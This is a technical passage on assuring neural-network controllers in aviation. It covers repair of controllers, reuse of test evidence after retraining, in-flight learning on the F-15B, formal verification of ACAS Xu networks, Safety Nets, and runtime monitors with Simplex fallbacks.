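Kresse and colleagues offer the strongest guarantee, but only for small controllers. Their controllers are logic circuits that divide the possible inputs into cells and give one command per cell. A repair can replace the command in chosen cells and leave every other cell identical, bit for bit. To choose the cells, they calculate every state the vehicle could reach. If some of these are collisions, they search backwards for an earlier point where a different command would avoid them, because a car near an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop in time.

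On a cruise controller, this changed about 8 percent of the behaviour, whereas two fine-tuning methods that also ended with a proof changed 48 and 97 percent. The local patches proposed in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) changed only 1.2 percent on a network that was safer to begin with, but the verifier couldn't handle the patched network, so there was no proof that it was safe.

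The guarantee of Kresse and colleagues covers every starting state in a stated set, as long as their equations for the vehicle's motion are right. Sampling cannot provide a guarantee this strong. One of their controllers had completed 1,000 simulated runs without an unsafe event, yet the analysis could not rule out a violation after three time steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to obtain a proof, though the danger may have existed only in the verifier's cautious approximations. The cruise controller takes two inputs, a distance and a speed, while a camera image contains millions of values. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

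### How much evidence survives retraining

A retrained model's failure rate is the old rate, minus the failures the update fixed, plus the ones it introduced. Engineers can therefore reuse the old evidence to the extent that they can limit the new failures:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of newly broken cases

If the new model gets an input wrong that the old model got right, the two models disagree on that input. Engineers can therefore look for newly broken cases by comparing the models' outputs, even without knowing the right answers. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) compared each repaired collision-avoidance network with its original at more than 24 million grid points. For a camera model, engineers can replay recorded flights through both versions.

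The following example shows what a repair can cost. Suppose Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft uses a learned landing function for three years, with pilots who can still take over. In 900,000 flight hours it fails once, when a low sun shines on a wet runway. By the formula for a test with one failure, this record supports, with 95 percent confidence, a rate below:

4.7 ÷ 900,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10^-6 per hour

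Engineers then fine-tune the model until it handles that approach correctly, but the fleet has flown no hours with the new weights. To support the same failure rate again, it would need to fly about 575,000 hours without a failure, which would take almost two years.

Now suppose the engineers could confine the repair to a patch that acts only in low sun on a wet runway:

new rate = rate of failures outside the patch + (share of time inside × failure rate inside)

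The model is unchanged outside the patch, so it should fail there no more often than the old model did overall, which was at most 5.2 × 10^-6 times per hour. Suppose the patch applies for one hour in 10,000, and the repaired model runs for 1,000 hours in those conditions without failing. Its failure rate in those conditions is then below 3 × 10^-3 per hour, which adds at most 3 × 10^-7 to the total. The engineers can claim a total failure rate of at most about 5.5 × 10^-6 per hour after 1,000 hours of new testing instead of 575,000. Each of the two bounds holds with 95 percent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 percent. The fleet would meet these conditions for only about 30 hours a year, so most of the testing would have to come from simulation or from flights planned to encounter them.

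To keep the old hours in this way, engineers would need:

- proof that the model's outputs are identical outside the patch, whose boundary they must define in terms of the model's own inputs
- a measurement, from recorded flights, of how often the patch applies
- failure-free tests inside the patch that represent those conditions properly
- evidence that the new commands don't steer the aircraft into situations it seldom met before, where the old hours show little

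"Low sun on a wet runway" has no simple definition in pixels, so engineers would probably have to rely on replay for a camera model. If the function runs for the last two minutes of each 90-minute flight and takes ten pictures a second, the three years contain 720 million pictures. If the two versions differ noticeably on one picture in 100,000, people would have to inspect 7,200 pictures. Flights with no harmful difference could count towards the new model's record, but only if the engineers hadn't used them for fine-tuning. Replay also can't show where the aircraft would have gone if the new model had been steering, so even small differences in commands need checking in simulation.

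### From the training computer to the aircraft

The weights can also change after training, when engineers prepare the model for the onboard computer. They often train with 32-bit numbers and then convert the weights to 8 bits to save memory and time. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart, and rounding moves each weight by up to 0.0039. For a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, the rounding errors could add up to as much as 3.9. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically 0.07 or less.

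If rounding shifts each of a classifier's scores by at most *d*, it cannot change the answer when the best score leads by more than 2*d*. Engineers can run the original and rounded models on their recorded inputs to find which answers change. For all other inputs, they need a proven value of *d*, and simple worst-case bounds like the 3.9 above can grow from layer to layer until they are too loose to help.

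Different hardware can alter a model's results even if the weights stay the same, because it may add numbers in a different order. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a close decision. Cima and colleagues therefore make it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when the model moves from the development environment to the aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants developers to document each conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the model. If developers later change the onboard platform, the earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically, and they must analyse which evidence to produce again.

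The most direct solution is to run the final tests with the converted model on the actual onboard computer. Kresse and colleagues avoid much of the problem by training controllers that can be converted exactly into logic circuits. These circuits need no floating-point multiplication, so there is no rounding that could differ between machines.

### Learning in flight

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes offline maintenance updates from updates made while a system operates. The main reason to let a flight controller learn during operation is that the aircraft may be damaged. An aircraft that has lost part of its tail no longer responds as its designers expected, so a model with fixed weights may not fit it.

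NASA and Boeing tested this idea on a modified F-15B fighter from 1999 to 2009, in the Intelligent Flight Control System programme. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. In the first, a neural network estimated the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, numbers that describe how strongly the aircraft responds to disturbances and to movements of its control surfaces. The network flown in 1999 was trained in advance. By 2003 the system could revise its estimates in flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of them, so the aircraft did not truly adapt.

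In the second phase, which flew from 2006 to 2008, the network acted on the controls directly. A conventional controller used a model of the aircraft to calculate the commands for a desired motion, and the network added corrections as it learned. Engineers compared flights with and without the network under simulated structural damage and control-surface faults. The network clearly improved pitch control with structural damage. With control-surface faults, pitch control improved slightly at best, and pilot-induced oscillations occasionally occurred in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and make the rocking worse.

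To restrain the learning, the engineers then changed the network's inputs, which had been too closely correlated. They also added a factor that steadily shrank the weights, and introduced dead zones in which small errors caused no learning. The results reported in 2009 were much better than the early ones.

A fixed limit on the size of the network's corrections would simplify the safety argument. Engineers could treat the corrections as an unknown disturbance of up to that size and show that the conventional controller can handle the worst case, whatever the network learns. But the network would lack full authority in the strict sense, and a limit tight enough to make it harmless might also prevent it from compensating for serious damage.

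### What a stability proof covers

Without such a limit, engineers can try to prove that the learning rule itself keeps the aircraft under control. Emami and colleagues describe controllers designed so that the tracking error, the gap between desired and actual motion, provably stays bounded. A version with a single adjustable weight shows how such a proof works:

d*e*/d*t* = −*k* × *e* + *w* × *φ* + *ε*

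d*w*/d*t* = −*γ* × *e* × *φ*

Here *e* is the tracking error, *w* is how far the weight is from its ideal value, and *φ* is the signal that the weight multiplies. The conventional controller has strength *k*, and *γ* is the learning rate. The last term, *ε*, is whatever the network cannot represent even with its ideal weight. The proof combines both errors into one quantity:

*V* = *e*^2 ÷ 2 + *w*^2 ÷ (2*γ*)

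The rate of change of *V* is −*k* × *e*^2 + *e* × *ε*, because the terms containing *φ* cancel. If *ε* never exceeds *E* in size, *V* falls whenever the tracking error is larger than *E* ÷ *k*. With *k* at 2 per second and *E* at 0.5 degrees per second, *V* falls whenever the error is above 0.25 degrees. Below this level, the weight may slowly drift. Dead zones and shrinking weights are standard remedies for this drift, and the F-15B team used both.

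A bounded error can still be too large. Suppose *ε* is zero and damage suddenly puts the weight 10 degrees per second from its ideal value. *V* cannot rise, so with a learning rate of 4 the tracking error can't exceed 10 ÷ √4 = 5 degrees. Just above a runway, that may be too much. Raising the learning rate to 100 reduces the bound to 1 degree, but Emami and colleagues warn that aggressive learning can drive the control surfaces to their limits or excite motions that the equations leave out. In either case the proof no longer applies.

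Basic versions of these proofs also assume that the controller can measure every relevant state and that the unknown effects depend only on those states. A false sensor reading like those in the 737 MAX crashes would violate the first assumption, and a gust of wind would violate the second. Researchers have extended the methods to relax both assumptions. The equations above also don't include a pilot, so they can't rule out oscillations like those on the F-15B.

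Testing can't easily fill these gaps, because the weights at any moment depend on everything that has happened in the flight. Two aircraft that start with the same weights will soon have different ones, so one aircraft's failure-free hours don't apply directly to the other. Engineers would need evidence that the learning rule works under every plausible flight history, including faults that nobody has foreseen. Emami and colleagues report that one of the programme's main lessons was that the controllers could behave unpredictably in unexpected conditions. In 2009 NASA began another project to find simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could verify.

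Regulators have put off deciding whether to approve models that keep learning after deployment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and will at first approve only "learned" models, which stay fixed after deployment, and EASA will initially accept only models trained offline. Of the networks that flew on the F-15B, only the pre-trained one from 1999 would meet those conditions.

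## Proof and exhaustive checking in place of testing by samples

A frozen model is a fixed formula, so engineers can analyse it as well as test it. A test shows what the model does with one input, while a proof can show what it does with every input in a region, including inputs that no test or flight has produced. If a proof ruled out a dangerous error throughout the operational design domain, engineers would not need 3 billion failure-free hours to show that the error is rare.

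### How a proof covers a whole region

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output lacks the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the property holds throughout the region.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate the search on a network with one input *x*, two hidden units *a* and *b*, and one output *y*:

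*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = *a* + *b*

Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* lies between −1 and 1.

In an exact method, the verifier treats each unit as either active, passing its value on, or inactive, giving zero. Once it fixes these states, only linear equations remain, and it can look for a solution with *y* above 1.5.

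| Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Output | Can *y* exceed 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | *y* = *x* | Only if *x* > 1.5, which is out of range |
| Inactive | Active | *y* = −*x* | Only if *x* < −1.5, which is out of range |
| Active | Active | *y* = 0, since *x* must be 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | *y* = 0, since *x* must be 0 | No |

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. But the number of cases doubles with each unit, and 300 units give about 2 × 10^90 cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long on some networks.

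The alternative is to calculate limits that the output cannot cross. Here *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. That is true but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which no value of *x* can cause. The verifier can split the range at zero. In each half one unit stays at zero, so *y* is at most 1. It can also limit each unit by a straight line instead of a single number:

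*a* ≤ (1 + *x*) ÷ 2 and *b* ≤ (1 − *x*) ÷ 2, so *y* ≤ 1

The two *x* terms cancel, and the proof needs no splitting. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, starts with linear limits like these and splits the problem only when they are too loose to decide it, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). This looseness grows quickly with the number of layers. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear limits with simple ranges, the result barely changed in a network with two layers of 256 units, but it moved by 750 or more in one with six layers.

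### Why a collision-avoidance table became a set of networks

The main test case for these methods has been ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots or unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. They used this model to calculate a score for every advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table.

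The table is too big for the aircraft's computer. Christensen and colleagues put the raw results at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after a roughly 180-fold reduction, the horizontal table for ACAS Xu, the unmanned version, exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, which take up less than 3 MB in total, to reproduce the table. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

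Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for neural networks, which also produce outputs for situations that fall between the simulated ones.

### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends a standard method for solving linear constraints. During the search, it temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then corrects it. It splits a unit into separate active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

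The researchers ran 171 checks covering ten properties, some on one network and some on dozens. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. For example, it proved that none of the 42 networks checked outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead in the situations specified. Proving another property on 41 networks took about 110 hours.

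Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 broke the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the fault was in the property they had written. The last counterexample revealed a real disagreement between a network and the table, and they planned to retrain the network to remove it. The retrained network would then need new proofs.

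The proofs are also not quite certain, because Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed. Its developers checked that rounding errors stayed small but could not guarantee that they never affected a result.

### From single answers to whole encounters

All ten properties concern single answers from the network, but avoiding a collision takes a series of answers, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the network's next input. Engineers call an analysis of the whole series "closed-loop".

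In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out the regions in which each advisory is safe, then used Reluplex to check whether their own networks ever gave an advisory outside its region. Reluplex found thousands of cases in which they did. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) calculated every way an encounter could unfold and showed that both horizontal and vertical systems can be safe if the aircraft stay within stated limits on their movements. Looser limits allowed potentially unsafe encounters.

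The early ACAS Xu networks did worse. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions through a simplified version of the system. Where they could not prove the simplified version safe, they refined the analysis until they found collisions in the original system too. A later closed-loop study, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), proved five of the 45 networks safe in every scenario it proposed. The results are compatible because a proof for chosen scenarios does not cover other encounters. They also show that a network can satisfy many sensible properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

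### A Boeing network with no table behind it

Engineers could compare the ACAS Xu networks with a table, but Boeing developed a collision-avoidance network by reinforcement learning in simulated encounters. Training rewarded the network for returning to its route and penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft. The network had eight inputs and two layers of 64 units, and it could turn the aircraft by up to 3 degrees per second. Engineers had already flown it in a controlled test with two aircraft.

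*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Cofer and two colleagues analysed this network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They asked whether, with the intruder exactly at the minimum distance, the network could choose a turn that brought the intruder closer when another turn would have kept it away. They did not attempt to analyse whole encounters.

They showed that when two aircraft fly at equal speed and their headings differ by more than 3 degrees, no turn available in the next second changes whether the gap is closing. They therefore searched only smaller differences, where the network's choice matters. Marabou found violations for every intruder direction they sampled. They suspected that the network had been trained too little in these conditions because the simulation seldom reached them.

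The researchers also defined the expected response in six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, and the network departed from it in five. But Marabou proved that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. In another check, a small change in the inputs switched the command from a strong left turn to a right turn, which could make the aircraft swing from side to side. Engineers can use the counterexamples to retrain the network, since they usually know the right response to each.

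### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues run their trained networks at every grid point in their table, compare each answer with the table and store the correct advisory wherever the two disagree. They call the combination of networks and stored corrections a Safety Net. Because it matches the table at every grid point, they did not have to prove anything about the networks' general behaviour.

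In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and uses the correction stored there, or the network's output if there is none. The corrections are part of the component, so the guarantee doesn't depend on another system overriding the network in time.

The networks only have to memorise a finite table, so the usual separation of training and test data does not apply. Even a poor network gives a correct system, though it needs more stored corrections. The researchers found that three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best. Training the networks only on the winning advisory, rather than on every advisory's score, typically cut the number of corrections at least tenfold.

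They built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, one horizontal and one vertical. The correction counts below follow from their accuracy figures.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
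| Memory for corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs when stored as a table. The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than the table, and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. Both would fit in a current flight computer and are fast enough, since each answer takes less than 0.1 milliseconds and ACAS X updates its advice once a second.

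The comparison favors the Safety Nets, because the simplified systems cover far fewer situations than ACAS X. The horizontal one, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain array storing only the advisory, at one byte per grid point, would take 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical. Both arrays would be smaller than the Safety Nets built so far. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

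Compression would matter more at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points per network. An array with one byte per point would need 48 GB for all 40 networks. If the networks were still right at 99.65 percent of points, the corrections alone would take about 2.2 GB at 13 bytes each, which is too much for a 512 MB computer. For the corrections to fit, the networks would have to be right at about 99.92 percent of points.

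### Grid points and the space between them

The Safety Net's guarantee holds at the grid points, but real aircraft are nearly always between them. The horizontal system's grid has one bearing every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or nearly 800 feet to one side at a distance of 10,000 feet. Because the system always rounds first, engineers know exactly what it will advise, but they haven't shown that the advice suits the intruder's true position. The original table-based systems instead interpolate between the scores at neighbouring grid points, so their advice may differ.

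An earlier design by Damour and colleagues, which Christensen and colleagues describe, covers the inputs in between. It divides the inputs into boxes, and verifiers try to prove that the network's answers agree with the table throughout each box. A fast method based on limits runs first, and exact solvers handle the boxes it leaves undecided. The system then stores the table's entries for any box without a proof. This guarantee is stronger, but Damour and colleagues had to fix both aircraft's speeds and consider only one value of the time until the aircraft reach the same height, which still left 304,000 boxes to check.

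Either method shows only that the system agrees with the table. If the designers' model of how intruders fly is wrong, the system will reproduce any resulting errors in the table. If a sensor reading is false, the system will give advice suited to that reading instead of the actual situation.

### Why a camera is different

These successes depend on three conditions, and a system that finds runways in camera images meets none of them.

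| Condition | Collision avoidance | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| A formal specification | A table, or limits on safe advice | Examples that people have labelled |
| Few inputs | Three to eight numbers | Thousands to millions of pixel values |
| A small network | A few hundred units | Often millions of weights |

At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured, a computer could check all 36.5 million points of the vertical system in about half an hour. But a colour picture of only 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 inputs, and if each can take 256 values, there are more than 10^19,500 possible pictures. Nearly all are meaningless noise, but nobody has a formula that picks out the ones a camera could take.

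Some researchers reduce the number of inputs by placing a second network in front of the first. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of this kind, based on a camera-guided taxiing system, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A generator network draws the view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. When the two networks are joined, the verifier has to cover only these four inputs. But any proof covers only the images the generator can draw, and a real camera may record a shadow or stain that the generator never produces.

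Cofer lists perception as a strength of machine learning but also as the hardest use to verify, because the networks are large and requirements are lacking. Cofer proposes that aviation start with networks that take only a few sensor readings and leave images until later. Networks with so few inputs might serve even the most critical functions.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition shows what current verifiers attempt. The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because verifiers can handle a large network if the region of inputs is small enough.

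| Benchmark | Network | What the verifier must cover |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 units | Specified ranges of five inputs |
| Safety of learned controllers | Controllers for systems with two to six state variables | Every state within set limits |
| Object detection | Much-reduced detector, 52 × 52 pixels | Small changes to a given picture |
| Vision transformer | Two or three layers, about 60% accurate | Changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value |
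| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million weights | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values of a given picture |

The image benchmarks all concern local robustness around a particular picture. A proof of local robustness covers infinitely many pictures, but they all look almost identical to the original, whereas a low sun changes a picture by far more than 1/255.

Making classifiers provably robust also still reduces their accuracy. One entry uses classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the classifier with the most proven answers was right 83.5 percent of the time. The verifier could prove that classifier's answer both right and stable for only 66 percent of pictures, with changes limited to 2/255. Across six such classifiers, the winning verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 checks undecided after spending 1,000 seconds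 on each.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take about 4 GB, before the verifier stores any of its own calculations. They divided the weights between two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks without changing the results. In full searches, however, the data that the verifier kept for each unit took more memory than the weights.

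Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but an onboard computer rounds every result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that check the program code itself, including the rounding. The best of these tools reached their limit at networks of 64 to 512 units, about the size of a single ACAS Xu network.

The verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, in some cases because a required counterexample was missing. The winner gave one such answer and 3,164 correct ones. That is a good result for a research tool, but a false proof could put a dangerous network into service on every aircraft of a type. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. The checker could be much simpler than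 the verifier, and engineers could develop it to the standards they already use for critical software.

### Turning a learned policy into a simpler program

Instead of building stronger verifiers, engineers can give them something simpler to check. In the taxiing benchmark, researchers approximated the joined networks with a set of linear formulas, each for one part of the input space. The verifier has to prove that the network's output *y* stays close to the formula:

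*A* × *x* + *b* + *L* ≤ *y* ≤ *A* × *x* + *b* + *U*

*A* and *b* define the formula, and *L* and *U* are the margins allowed below and above it. For the two-unit network at the start of this section, a flat line at 0.5 needs a margin of 0.5 on each side. Two sloping lines, −*x* for negative inputs and *x* for positive ones, fit exactly. Once the verifier has proved that the margins hold, engineers can use the formulas to work out how the aircraft could move, and the result also holds for the network.

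Engineers could go further and install the simpler program on the aircraft instead of the network. They might run the network on many inputs and fit a decision tree to its outputs. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the intruder is within 5,000 feet, that ends in a command. A tree with 1,000 endings divides the inputs into 1,000 boxes with one command each, and engineers can check every box against the regions where that command is safe. They don't have to prove that the tree matches the network, because the network isn't used in flight. The logic circuits that Kresse and colleagues repaired are similar, except that training produces the checkable form directly.

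Converting a network to a decision tree reduces performance. A small tree gives the same command across a range of inputs where the network would have adjusted it, and a tree detailed enough to match the network may be too large for anyone to review. Conversion works best when each input is meaningful by itself, like distance or speed. A tree that tested the brightness of single pixels could change its output whenever the runway moved slightly across the picture.

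## Monitors that watch a learned controller and switch to a fallback

Proof and exhaustive checking have so far worked mainly for small networks with few inputs. Engineers who want to use a larger network can leave it unproven and check what it does to the aircraft during flight. A runtime monitor compares the aircraft's state with set limits and switches to a simpler controller before the aircraft crosses one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends this approach because testing and verification can't guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

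### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the usual arrangement the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace it to a 1994 proposal for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. On an aircraft, it would repeat a cycle like this several times a second:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as a turn.
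2. The monitor works out whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over one cycle later.
3. If so, a switch passes the learned controller's command to the control surfaces.
4. If not, the switch connects the fallback at once, and it flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already verified.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, reduce the safety argument to three claims, none of which is about how the learned controller works. The monitor transfers control before the system becomes unsafe, the fallback can keep the system safe from that point, and neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the fallback fail.

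Nesti and colleagues addressed the last claim by dividing one chip into two isolated domains. The neural network ran in one, under an ordinary operating system. The other domain held the monitor, the fallback and the connections to sensors and motors, so a crash or cyberattack in the network's domain could not easily reach them. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover, the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. An aircraft would need more hardware, because a failure of the chip would disable both domains.

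The monitor can check either the learned controller's commands or the state of the aircraft. Winther and Fredriksen point out that checking commands limits the controller to those the monitor recognises as acceptable, even when an unusual command is better. If the state changes slowly enough, a monitor that checks the state can wait to see the effect of a command and intervene at the last possible moment.

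This arrangement also makes the learned controller easier to change. If the safety argument doesn't depend on how the controller works internally, engineers can retrain it without invalidating the evidence for the monitor and fallback. Winther and Fredriksen would even let the controller keep learning during operation.

### Finding the last moment to switch

The last possible moment depends on what the fallback can do. Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second straight towards a geofence, and the fallback is a level turn banked at 60 degrees. The radius of the turn is:

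*R* = *V*^2 ÷ (*g* × tan *φ*) = 200^2 ÷ (9.81 × tan 60°) ≈ 2,350 metres

*V* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the bank angle. The aircraft needs this much room to turn parallel to the fence. If it takes two seconds to roll into the turn, it needs another 400 metres.

The monitor's own delay adds a little more distance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) shows that a monitor which checks every *ε* seconds must look 2*ε* seconds further ahead than the fallback needs, and must finish each calculation within *ε* seconds. At ten checks a second, the extra look-ahead adds 40 metres. The switch must therefore happen about 2.8 kilometres from the fence, or about 7.5 kilometres with a gentler bank of 30 degrees. An aircraft already flying parallel to the fence could come much closer, so engineers can't describe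 the switching boundary as a single distance.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate the boundary during flight. Their software simulates the fallback from the aircraft's current state and finds:

margin = the smallest distance from any limit along the fallback's path

The path must also end in a state that the fallback can keep safe indefinitely. As long as the margin is positive, a safe path exists, whatever the pilot or learned controller has done.

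Instead of switching abruptly, they blend the two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback's command

*λ* = e^(−*β* × margin)

The constant *β* sets how sharply the fallback takes over. The fallback supplies less than 1 percent of the command when *β* × margin is 5, and all of it when the margin reaches zero.

The guarantee depends on the equations in the simulation. Singletary and colleagues treat the aircraft as a single point and leave out wind. In the geofence example, a wind of 25 metres per second towards the fence would carry the aircraft about 500 metres further during the turn, so a boundary calculated for still air would be too close to the fence. Engineers would have to add a margin for the strongest wind they expect.

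Nesti and colleagues describe another way to find the boundary, using a method from stability theory that gives a region from which the fallback is certain to recover. The region is usually smaller than the true one, so any error makes the monitor switch earlier than it needs to. Monitors can also calculate every state the system might reach next, but this may take too much computing power for systems with many variables. Nesti and colleagues couldn't easily write equations for every danger to the rover, so they simply limited its speed and how close it could get to obstacles.

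Checking in flight can take far less computation than proving safety in advance, because the monitor only has to cover states the aircraft could soon reach. A complete check of a grid with 100 points for each of six variables covers 10^12 points. A check along a single known path needs only about 100, by the reasoning of Henzinger and colleagues. The aircraft's exact path is uncertain, so the monitor must cover a region around the predicted path, but that region is small if the prediction extends only a few seconds ahead.

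### ASTM F3269

The industry practice for this kind of design is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM. It offers run-time assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for complex functions, including off-the-shelf products not developed to aerospace standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group from the FAA, Boeing and the German aerospace centre DLR, among others, explained the thinking behind the 2021 revision while it was under way. The standard's title then still referred to unmanned aircraft, but the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems in general.

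F3269 does not lower the standard for the function as a whole. According to the scope statement listed by the AI Standards Hub, the run-time assurance components must meet the design assurance level that the safety assessment requires. If a failure of the monitor or fallback could be catastrophic, the required level is Level A.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) presents such a monitor for a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway's centreline while taxiing. One of its rules raises an alarm if the heading is off by more than 10 degrees and does not return to within 8 degrees in about 10 seconds. If any rule raises an alarm, the aircraft could estimate its position from its last known position and movement, or stop and contact a remote operator.

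Another rule checks that the network's estimate of the distance from the centreline is within a plausible range. This catches absurd estimates but misses plausible wrong ones, such as placing the aircraft on the centreline when it is 10 metres to the left. The monitor can detect that error only if it has another source for the position, and He and colleagues allow for inputs from redundant sensors.

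### The arithmetic of monitor and fallback

With a monitor and a fallback, a catastrophe can happen in two ways. The monitor may miss a dangerous error, or it may raise an alarm and the fallback may then fail:

failure rate = *m* × *u* + *a* × *f*

Here *m* is the rate of dangerous errors by the learned controller, *u* the share of them that the monitor misses, *a* the rate of alarms, and *f* the chance that the fallback fails when it takes over. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor raises an alarm once in 100 hours. To keep each part within 10^-9 per hour, engineers need:

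*u* ≤ 10^-9 ÷ 10^-3 = 10^-6

*f* ≤ 10^-9 ÷ 10^-2 = 10^-7

The monitor may miss at most one dangerous error in a million, and the fallback may fail at most once in 10 million activations. If both were at these limits, the total would be 2 × 10^-9, so engineers would have to tighten the limits, for example by halving both.

The learned controller can therefore be a million times less reliable than the function as a whole. But demonstrating the function's reliability through service experience alone would take just as long as it would for an unguarded model. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses no more than one error in a million, the monitor must catch 3 million dangerous errors in a row. At one error per 1,000 hours, that takes 3 × 10^9 hours. Testing the fallback over the 3 × 10^7 activations it needs would also take 3 × 10^9 hours.

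The advantage of a monitor is that engineers can deliberately produce the errors that should activate it. They can simulate an aircraft steering towards a geofence from millions of positions, speeds and angles, and check that the monitor acts in time. They may also be able to prove that it does. Neither method requires them to predict which inputs will mislead the neural network.

### Why the monitor should be simple

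Bloomfield and Rushby reserve very strong claims for guards so well assured that engineers can consider them "possibly perfect" or "probably fault-free". The reasoning is the same as Rushby's for conventional software. Suppose engineers are 95 percent confident that a monitor has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, let *q* be the share of the controller's dangerous errors that it would miss. The rate of missed errors is then:

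10^-3 × 0.05 × *q* ≤ 10^-9, so *q* ≤ 2 × 10^-5

Engineers then have to show that the monitor, if faulty, would miss no more than one error in 50,000. To do so, they need it to catch about 150,000 simulated errors without a miss, compared with 3 million for a monitor they know nothing about. The simulated errors must resemble those the controller would make in service.

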